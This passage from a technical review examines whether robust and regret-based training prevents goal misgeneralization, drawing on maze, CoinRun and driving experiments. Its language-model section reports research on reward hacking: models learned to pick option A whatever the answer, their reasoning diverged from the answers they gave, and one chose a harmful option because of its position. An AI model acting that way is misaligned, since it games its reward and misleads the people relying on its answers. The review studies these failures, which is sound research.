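*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares several uncertainty sets. One of them, the contamination set, mixes the nominal distribution with a fixed share of any other distribution, so it can give some probability to any state in the model. The reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of p and q, also allows outcomes to which the nominal distribution gives zero probability, because it becomes infinite only when an alternative rules out something that the nominal distribution allows.

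The name of a distance does not always show which states a set reaches, so a designer who wants to know whether a set covers a moved coin has to check the formula. Total variation is half the L1 distance, and in its plain form it allows new outcomes. But *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work on learning with such sets defined it in a way that excludes them. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) also does this, with a definition based on the ratio of the alternative probability to the nominal one. The name KL is ambiguous too, since Love and Bayraksan list three papers that use it for the reverse divergence.

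The difference affects much of the field. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, describes KL as the most common divergence of its family for these sets. Unlike KL sets, the L1 sets of Russel and colleagues allow some probability for transitions that never appeared in the data.

### When the worst case lies somewhere else

An uncertainty set can include outcomes where the coin has moved and still give the two policies the same worst-case value. Suppose the setup step can also put the agent in the wrong place, and the L1 ball of radius 0.1 covers every combination of agent and coin positions. The agent can then start in cell 0 with the coin in cell 4, in which case the episode ends at once and no policy earns any reward. The ball allows 0.05 of probability to be moved, and the worst case for "go to the coin" moves all of it to this start. That lowers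 the policy's worst-case value to 0.708, the same as for "go right".

Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. If the best achievable worst-case return from some state is zero, a total-variation set of radius ρ has the same effect on worst-case return as multiplying future value by 1 − ρ and then considering only next states that the nominal kernel allows. Here ρ is 0.05, which gives 0.95 × 0.745. This result lets an algorithm find a robust policy using only data from the training environment. It also makes the score less useful for telling goals apart, because the score no longer depends on what the agent does when the coin is on the left.

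Worst-case return can therefore separate the two goals only if the agent reaches a state where they conflict, and even then it may not. Regret still separates them in this example, because "go to the coin" does as well as possible under every kernel, while "go right" falls short under any kernel that moves the coin to the left. Shortfalls of this kind are central to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument for training on regret.

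### Exact planning and trained networks

When two policies tie, a designer can still end up with the right one. For a problem as small as the corridor, a computer can calculate the best action for every combination of agent and coin positions. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly updates it from the reward and the values of possible next states. If the agent is in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 0, moving left leads to the reward. No episode has ever contained this state, but value iteration still gives the correct action there because it uses the written reward and the kernel directly, so the 
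resulting policy is "go to the coin".

Grand-Clément distinguishes optimal policies from uniformly optimal ones. An optimal policy achieves the best return for a given distribution of starting states, but it may act badly in states it never reaches from those starts. A uniformly optimal policy achieves the best return from every starting state. "Go right" is optimal when the coin always starts in cell 4, but it is not uniformly optimal. Most of the algorithms in Grand-Clément's notes return uniformly optimal policies, and such policies also exist for rectangular uncertainty sets. If the reward is correct and the state includes the coin's position, an exact planner that returns such a policy cannot misgeneralize a goal as the CoinRun agent did.

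A budget makes this protection less reliable. It limits the total cost from a particular start, so the best policy may change with the start. Some solvers also compute how often the agent visits each state and leave the action open in states it never visits. Such a solver could correctly return "go right" for the corridor, because the problem as posed does not include cases where the coin is elsewhere.

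Training a neural network leaves much more undetermined. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward in the episodes the agent experiences. Those weights also determine its actions in every other state, where no reward has corrected them. What the network does there depends on which patterns it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then offering it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fitted everything it had experienced. Because the network preferred colour over shape, the agent went for the gem in 89% of cases, excluding mazes where the way to the gem led through the line.

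A larger uncertainty set may not correct this, because a robust training algorithm also needs information about the states that the larger set makes reachable. Lu and colleagues prove this with a simple example. A good state gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state gives none. The agent starts in the good state and, under the nominal kernel, always stays there. The uncertainty set also allows a transition to the bad state with probability ρ. From there, one of two actions is more likely to lead back, but an agent trained only under the nominal kernel cannot learn which because it never visits the bad state.

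For example, suppose an episode lasts three steps, ρ is 0.1, and the two actions lead back with nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. An agent that guesses wrong loses 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07 of its worst-case return, however long it trains. Lu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in general. The problem remains in practice if the nominal kernel leads to the bad state with a tiny probability, such as 2^−H in an episode of H steps, because the agent would need exponentially many episodes to learn about that state. An algorithm avoids this problem if it can sample transitions from any state it chooses or has data that covers the bad state.

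Many training methods are closer to the harder case. For example, the agents of Mankowitz and colleagues acted only in the standard simulator during training. The requirement is even stricter for goals, because the agent must meet levels with the coin in other places, and the reward there must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. They study whether a training objective permits a misgeneralized goal, not which goal a particular network tends to learn.

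### What lies outside the set

Pursuing a proxy is a property of the policy, and 𝒫 contains only kernels, so no member of 𝒫 can represent an agent with the wrong goal, however large the set is. If designers have verified that a particular network stays within budget under every kernel in 𝒫, that guarantee still holds whatever goal the network pursues, and its return is at least the worst case they calculated. As long as the model and the starting odds are right, a wrong goal can reduce the written reward below that level only under a kernel outside 𝒫.

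Designers also cannot solve the problem by putting every possible kernel into the set. In the corridor, that set would include a kernel under which every move fails. The worst-case return would then be zero for every policy, so every policy would be an optimal solution to the robust problem.

Whether a worst case over transitions distinguishes a proxy from the intended goal can therefore depend on the uncertainty set. No KL ball around a kernel that always puts the coin in cell 4 distinguishes "go right" from the intended goal, but an L1 ball over the coin's position does. A proxy goes undetected by all sets of kernels over a given list of states only if those states omit whatever separates it from the intended goal, as when the corridor model records only the agent's cell.

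Suppose the states, starting probabilities, reward and cost are fixed. For each set 𝒫 of transition models under which the intended policy never reaches certain histories, there are other policies that match it on every history it can reach and choose differently on the rest. No criterion based on return, cost or regret over 𝒫 can rank the intended policy above these others, but they will act differently from it as soon as deployment produces one of the histories it never reached under 𝒫.

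## Does training on worst-case environments instil the intended goal?

Training on worst-case environments can instil the intended goal, depending on which environments are available and how "worst" is defined. Choosing the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return tends to find cases where a proxy goal fails. If training instead selects the environments with the lowest return, it may settle on cases where no agent could succeed, which provide no information about goals. The main experiments use video games and small mazes, where researchers can move the reward and watch where the agent goes.

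### Moving the reward in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues varied the obstacles and enemies in CoinRun but not the position of the coin, so their agent learned to get through unfamiliar levels without learning to go for the coin. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of training levels made the agents run past the coin much less often in tests, and higher percentages helped more.

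Limited variety helped less in their maze task. The cheese had always been in the upper right corner, so the researchers let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese when the region is small.

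In a third task, Keys and Chests, the proxy was a useful means to the intended objective. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

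One agent can also contain more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

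### Average return, lowest return and regret

These experiments used domain randomization, which draws training levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to earn a high average return. In adversarial environment design, a program called the adversary instead chooses levels in response to the agent's current weaknesses. Choosing levels where the agent's return is low trains it for maximin return, the objective of a robust MDP, with levels in place of transition kernels. Choosing levels where its regret is high trains it for minimax regret.

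Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed using regret because adversaries that minimized return tended to build mazes with unreachable goals. Their method trains a second agent and rewards the adversary for the difference between the two agents' returns. An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. Dennis and colleagues trace all three approaches to older rules for decisions under ignorance. They link domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, minimizing return to Wald's maximin rule, and regret to Savage's minimax regret.

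Two small mazes show the difference. In both, a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. In one maze, walls seal off the cheese. In the other, the cheese is reachable but not in the corner.

| Policy | Return, sealed maze | Return, open maze | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

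Every policy has a worst-case return of 0, because no policy can score in the sealed maze. Maximin return therefore gives no reason to prefer the mouse that goes to the cheese. Regret does, because it measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable return. In the sealed maze the best achievable return is 0, so every policy has zero regret, but in the open maze the corner-seeker has a regret of 1.

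A constraint requiring the mouse to reach the cheese in every maze would not help, because no policy could satisfy it in the sealed maze.

Maximin return also picks the right policy if we replace the sealed maze with one that has the cheese in the corner. The cheese-seeker then scores 1 in both mazes, while the corner-seeker scores 1 in one and 0 in the other, so their worst-case returns are 1 and 0. More generally, if the best achievable return is the same number V in every level, the regret in each level is V minus the return. The largest regret is then V minus the lowest return, so minimax regret and maximin return rank all policies in the same order.

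Maximin return can fail to discourage unintended behaviour when the highest achievable return differs between levels, and an unsolvable level is the extreme case. Suppose that rewards are discounted and that the highest achievable return is 0.3 in a long maze with the cheese in the corner and 0.9 in another maze with the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that always visits the corner before going to the cheese might score 0.3 in the first maze and 0.4 in the second. Its worst-case return of 0.3 is as high as any policy can achieve, so maximin return does not discourage the detour. Minimising the largest regret would, because the mouse's regret in the second maze is 0.5.

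Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure is wider than the range of returns within each. For example, suppose that success always earns between 0.8 and 1, and failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 0.2. Any policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 0.7, so minimax regret rules it out.

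### What each training objective permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied this reasoning to goal misgeneralization. They count a level as distinguishing if its shortfall exceeds C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so they consider every policy within some tolerance ε of it.

The first theorem concerns average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and loses more than βC of the return it could have earned. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels, by definition, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

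Suppose every maze is solvable, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training stops once the mouse's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A corner-seeking mouse scores 0.99, which is close enough for training to stop. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of mazes in deployment, the same mouse scores 0.05.

The second theorem shows that minimax regret does not permit this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so it earns within ε of the best possible return for any mix of those levels. In the example, the corner-seeker's worst-case regret is 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Rare levels count fully because the adversary can choose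 them every time. The proof holds for any proxy, so the designers don't need to guess it in advance.

Another theorem, in an appendix, deals with maximin return. The adversary chooses the levels where even the best policy earns least. A policy can be optimal for maximin return if it does as well as possible in those levels and, in every other level, earns the lowest achievable return that is at least as high. If one level is unsolvable and returns cannot be negative, every policy is optimal, including the corner-seeker. The theorem guarantees that a policy with a low return exists but, unlike the theorem on average return, does not show that this policy pursues the proxy rather than doing nothing.

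### Experiments in three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze tasks to test these objectives with neural networks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and was tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

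| Task | Intended objective | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization earned low returns on the distinguishing levels. They still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy, which shows that they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal. Although 2% of varied levels made a large difference in CoinRun, a designer cannot assume that a few percent will be enough in a new task.

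The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them, prioritized level replay, stores and reuses the levels where it estimates the agent's regret to be highest. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version led to the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. In most cases the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they appeared in the underlying distribution, as the theory predicts.

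The results depended heavily on how well the adversary could measure regret. In one version, a search algorithm calculated the best possible return for each level exactly, and ACCEL was then robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, even 1 in 100,000. That calculation is usually infeasible outside such small mazes, so the researchers also tried a practical estimate of regret, which is the highest return the agent has ever earned in a level minus the average return it earns there now.

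This estimate can miss the failures that matter. If a mouse has always gone to the corner of a maze and never reached the cheese, its highest and current returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret may be close to 1. The problem was worse in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels contained only 3 chests, compared with 10 in ordinary levels, so agents were less likely to earn a high return by luck. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in this task.

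Longer training with domain randomization was only a partial substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, domain randomization was less robust even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. This fits the first theorem, since longer training reduces ε by bringing the agent closer to the optimum, but a very small α requires a very small ε.

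The maze's encoding also affected which goal the agents learned. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally used six channels to mark the dish's position and one to mark the cheese's. With one channel for each, all the methods were fairly robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding channels for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

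Even successful agents failed in some situations. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Agents trained with more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but several still missed it in some. A good average on distinguishing levels can therefore hide situations in which the agent pursues the proxy.

### When the adversary looks for low returns

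Abdel Sadek and colleagues also turned the regret-based methods into maximin methods by having the adversary keep the levels with the lowest returns. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator. The proportion fell somewhat when distinguishing levels were common, but most stored levels were still unsolvable.

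The resulting agents did badly on ordinary levels as well as distinguishing ones, so their failure was one of capability. The researchers suspect that the adversary kept choosing levels in which the agent never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The experiment is good evidence against using maximin return when some levels are unsolvable, but it did not produce a skilled agent that pursued the wrong goal.

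The result also does not carry over directly to every robust MDP. When Mankowitz and colleagues trained simulated robots for the worst of several altered bodies, the robots could still do their tasks, and robust training increased their returns. The uncertainty set was small enough to exclude environments where success was impossible, but it also contained no change that would make pursuing a proxy differ from pursuing the intended goal. A designer who enlarges such a set to include environments where the reward has moved must either exclude those where success is impossible or judge policies by regret.

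### What regret training requires

Regret training works only if the adversary can reach distinguishing levels. Replay can reuse a rare distinguishing level but cannot create one, and the edits in the main version of ACCEL never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. This required a generator that could move the cheese, but the designers did not need to know the proxy.

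In another test, the researchers limited the distinguishing levels in training to mazes with the cheese in a square region near the corner, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. Domain randomization failed at every region size they tried, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. Adversarial training can therefore sometimes work even when the adversary cannot choose the exact situations that come up in deployment, but the theorem only covers levels that the adversary could have chosen.

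The reward in these levels must also be correct. Suppose a simulator moves the parcel robot's addressee to the west wing, but a programming error still awards the ten points at the old desk. A robot that delivers the parcel correctly then appears to have high regret, and training will push it back towards the empty desk. The adversary may choose such levels especially often, because it selects for high regret whether the error is in the reward or in the policy.

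The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose a mouse must choose between two closed doors, with cheese behind only one. The best expected return it can guarantee is 0.5, by choosing at random, while a mouse that knew the right door would get 1. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two versions. Minimax regret then also permits a regret of up to 0.5 in levels where the cheese is visible, because this does not increase the policy's largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of their theorem for such cases, which adds the unavoidable regret to the permitted loss.

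In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) pointed out that learning stops once the agent's regret everywhere is no higher than this unavoidable amount, even if the agent could still improve in some levels. The adversary then chooses only levels where no agent can reduce regret further. In the example, it would keep presenting the two doors while the mouse still ran past visible cheese in some other mazes. Beukman and colleagues proposed a stricter objective that also requires good performance in the remaining levels, and agents trained with their algorithm kept learning after ordinary regret training had stalled.

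### Robustness to dynamics and spurious correlations

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a robust constrained MDP and then tested it where the intended objective and a proxy call for different behaviour. Mankowitz et al. altered the robots' bodies but kept the tasks the same. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. separated the goals but used no cost budget. A direct test could use CoinRun with varying gravity and a limit on collisions, keep the coin at the right-hand end throughout training, and then move it. If the uncertainty set never moves the coin, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end score equally under the robust objective, so any preference for the coin would have to come from the network or the training algorithm.

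*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest experiment, which studied agents that learn a misleading correlation between two parts of the state. For example, a self-driving car may train where traffic is heavy by day and light at night, because both brightness and traffic depend on things the car does not observe. The car may then drive badly when a special event causes heavy traffic at night.

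Ding and colleagues argue that a standard uncertainty set is the wrong shape for this problem. A small ball around the training kernel excludes heavy traffic at night, while a ball large enough to include it also includes many impossible changes, which makes the agent too cautious. They instead vary only the distribution of the hidden cause. This produces unusual but plausible combinations, much as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

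They proved that the difference is large in some problems. If an episode has T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the best policy for the standard robust MDP can earn at least T/8 less than the best policy for their version when both face the worst distribution of the hidden cause. This is an eighth of the highest possible return, and the result holds for every radius of the standard ball. Their algorithm also outperformed all the methods they compared it with in tests on eight driving and manipulation tasks.

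These results support the claim that robustness to general changes in dynamics does not necessarily protect against a learned shortcut. They are less direct evidence about goals, because a car that expects light traffic at night may be trying to reach the right destination and doing it badly, which would be a failure of capability. The experiments also had no cost constraint, so they don't show how a safety budget would affect what the agent learns.

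### Goals that persist through later training

A designer might try to fix a misgeneralized goal by retraining the agent on better environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's earlier training affects its later goals. Their agents learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 learned to reach one object, and the other 96 then had a second stage of training with a red or black object as the goal.

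Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes the agents had never seen, running 100 episodes for each pair. The agents had trained with only one object present, so their training had not taught them how to choose between two.

The agents' choices were still quite consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, so that a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs of objects. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The predictions could not have been this accurate if the agents had behaved erratically outside their training conditions.

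Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. For example, one that had learned to reach crosses could still favour them after training on a different shape. If the first and second goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and paid less attention to the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with noticeably different preferences.

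Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found in their yellow gem experiment. The two studies used different objects and training, so designers should not expect a simple rule about which feature a network will prefer. Brown and Young had some success predicting preferences from the training history. Their model uses a few variables for the value the agent places on each feature, and its predictions also held for types of training it had not been fitted to.

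In robust training, the timing of distinguishing levels may therefore matter as well as their number. An agent that encounters them only after it has learned a proxy may keep some of its preference for that proxy. Brown and Young did not test this directly, because their second stage introduced a new goal instead of correcting an old one, and they used neither an adversary nor a cost constraint.

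### The dispute over language models

It is less clear whether language models misgeneralize goals in this sense. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. They rated goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible" based on a single study, by Betley and colleagues. They thought the behaviour in that study might be random or inconsistent rather than a sign of a misgeneralized goal, and they found goal misgeneralization itself poorly defined.

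The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it is not a probability. It leaves out recent work, because they searched for studies only up to August 2025 and covered models released by the middle of that year. The game and maze experiments did not count towards the rating, because the review was about general-purpose AI.

A newer experiment addresses the complaint about random behaviour. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

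Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B chose it 94% of the time and answered only 31% of the questions correctly. Without the biased training, it chose A 26% of the time and answered 82% correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time, and its accuracy was about 26%, close to the quarter or so that a model would get right by always choosing A from four options.

The models' written reasoning often showed that they could still do the mathematics. Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning reached the correct result but the model chose the wrong option, usually A. They used a program to compare the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and a second language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

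| Model | Number check, random positions in training | Number check, always A | Model judge, random positions in training | Model judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods disagree considerably for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rate is uncertain. But both show a large increase for three of these models, which is hard to explain as random error or a loss of mathematical ability. Another test, with a harmful and an honest option, also showed a systematic preference based on the options' position. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B.

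The experiment meets the main conditions for goal misgeneralization because the reward was correct, a proxy earned the same reward in training, and several models kept the ability to do the intended task. It is more debatable whether "choose A" is a goal. It predicts the models' answers well, but it is a much simpler rule than finding a way through a maze. The correct answer was also always A in the training data, whereas developers normally vary its position. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems despite the biased training, but Llama 3.1-8B collapsed, which shows that size alone does not protect a model.

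As in Brown and Young's mazes, later training did not always remove what the models had learned. Mishra and colleagues gave the affected models 200 more training steps with the correct answers in random positions. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 general-knowledge and science questions. Testing only on mathematics could therefore make a model look more fully corrected than it was.

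*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of how training can favour one policy over another when both earn the same reward. Its model mixes several fixed policies, each with its own weight. Training raises a policy's score if its reward is above average and lowers it if its reward is below average. The size of the change is proportional to the policy's current weight times the difference between its reward and the average, and the scores determine the new weights.

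Suppose two policies both earn a reward of 1 and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, while a third earns 0 and has a weight of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the first policy's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 and the second's at 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. The first policy's lead over the second grows even though they earn the same reward. If the first pursues a proxy and the second the intended objective, training strengthens the model's initial preference for the proxy.

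Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, to show that training can select a policy that behaves badly elsewhere. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

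The researchers had built both characters into the model beforehand. They present the result as proof that such failures are possible and do not claim that the failures arise this way naturally. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, nobody had taught the models to prefer option A before the biased training began.

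## Can unknown goals be written into the uncertainty set?

Designers can write an unknown reward into the uncertainty set, and the resulting policy will hedge between the rewards they listed. This helps when they are unsure what to reward, but it does not determine what goal a trained network will pursue, because a network can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. Designers could instead try to list the goals that training might produce, but researchers mostly lack the knowledge about training needed to make a useful list.

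### A worst case over rewards

Suppose designers know exactly how the parcel robot moves but have several candidate reward functions. They can put the candidates in a set ℛ and look for the policy π that achieves the following:

maximize: min over r ∈ ℛ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Grand-Clément shows that the problem is much easier when the kernel is fixed and Nature chooses the reward than when the kernel is uncertain. A policy and a kernel together determine how often the robot takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so it is linear in the reward. If a policy makes 4 discounted visits to the addressee's desk and 2 to the lobby, and the reward is zero everywhere else, its return is 4 times the desk's reward plus 2 times the lobby's. But changing the kernel changes the frequencies themselves,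 because one different transition affects every later step.

Linearity makes rectangularity unnecessary, because finding the worst reward function only means minimizing a linear function over ℛ, even when the rewards in different states depend on each other. If ℛ is a finite list, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The program maximizes a number t over the achievable frequencies, subject to the return under every listed reward being at least t. A list of candidate costs fits into the same program, because the worst cost is within budget exactly when each of them is.

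A drawback of linked rewards is that there may be no policy that is optimal from every starting state. An exact planner protects against misgeneralized goals by finding such a policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent makes a single choice in one of two states, and the same unknown number affects the rewards in both. If the agent always starts in the second state, it should always take the safe action there, but if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the safe action in the second state only half the time. This is because the risky action gives more reward exactly when the first state gives less.

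### When the kernel is uncertain too

A joint set 𝒰 contains pairs of a reward and a kernel, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over these pairs. The reward can then vary with the kernel, such as when a delivery is worth less on days when the floor is wet. But if the reward depends on the next state, the expected reward of an action multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown rewards, so the problem is no longer linear.

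Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can then be NP-hard, although the joint set is convex and Nature's choices in different states are independent. In the proof, the agent makes one move and lands on a random point of a network. Nature chooses the probability of each point, and the reward for landing on a point is minus the total probability of its neighbours. The expected reward is therefore minus the probability that two independent draws land on neighbouring points. Its lowest possible value is −1 + 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, so the worst case is −2/3 when k = 3. An efficient way to compute the worst case would therefore give k, which is NP-hard to find.

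The difficulty disappears under some common assumptions. If rewards do not depend on the next state, a convex joint set with independent choices in each state is about as easy to handle as a set of kernels. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on joint uncertainty assume this. Designers can also avoid the difficulty by letting Nature choose the reward and the kernel independently of each other, and separately for every state and action, but then the set can no longer represent the link between wet floors and the value of a delivery.

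### Turning an unknown reward into an unknown transition

Designers can also express uncertainty about the reward entirely through the transition kernel. They add a state variable that records which candidate reward applies. A setup step chooses its value before the agent's first move, and the value stays fixed afterwards. A single, known reward function then applies whichever candidate the variable indicates, so the only unknown is the probability of each value in the setup step. The policy must not observe the variable, or the agent would know which reward it faced.

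Suppose a robot takes one parcel a day to desk A or desk B. Under the first candidate reward, desk A pays 1 point and desk B pays nothing, and under the second it is the other way round. The discount factor is 0.9, so earning a point every day gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the setup step chooses the first reward with probability q, and the robot goes to desk A with probability x each day, the expected return is:

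10 · [q·x + (1 − q)·(1 − x)]

For any x, the return is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1. At those two points the return is 10(1 − x) and 10x, which are the returns under the two candidate rewards. The worst case over transitions therefore equals the worst case over rewards. The best choice is x = 1/2, with a worst-case return of 5.

Grand-Clément uses the same pair of rewards to show how much the agent's return depends on what it observes. In the standard definition, a policy responds to past states and actions but not to past rewards. If the robot could also see its points, it could pick a desk at random on the first day and learn which one gives points. Its expected return would then be 9.5, with 0.5 from the first day and 9 from the rest.

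This advantage disappears if ℛ also contains the averages of the two rewards. Nature can then choose a reward that gives half a point at either desk, so the robot learns nothing from its points and its worst-case return is 5 again. The hidden variable cannot represent this averaged reward unless the designers add it to their list.

Robustness to uncertain dynamics can cover doubt about the reward if the state includes a suitable hidden variable. But the designers must still write down every candidate reward, and the agent must act without seeing part of the state, which generally makes planning harder.

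### Regularization as robustness to rewards

Some standard training methods hedge against uncertain rewards without a list of candidates. Regularization subtracts a penalty from the training objective, for example to stop the policy from becoming too predictable. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that when the kernel is known, planning for the worst reward in a set around the written one is equivalent to subtracting a penalty on the policy.

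In the simplest case, Nature can change the rewards of the actions in each state, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most α. The penalty in that state is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. With two actions and α = 1, an agent that always takes the same action loses 1, because Nature puts the whole change on that action. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability loses only about 0.71, because Nature must split the change between both.

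Other penalties correspond to less intuitive sets. One common method gives the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. In Derman and colleagues' equivalence, the matching set lets Nature add ln(1/p) or more to the reward of an action that the policy takes with probability p. The smallest addition is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy shifts this range by ln d, where d is the action's probability under the reference policy. Both sets change whenever the policy changes, so they are not fixed lists of what the designers might want.

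The equivalence saves a lot of computation. On a five-by-five grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues' regularized method evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds, while a standard robust method took 54.8 seconds. An ordinary penalty on the policy is not enough for uncertain transitions, which also require a penalty that depends on the values of future states. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to learning with neural networks.

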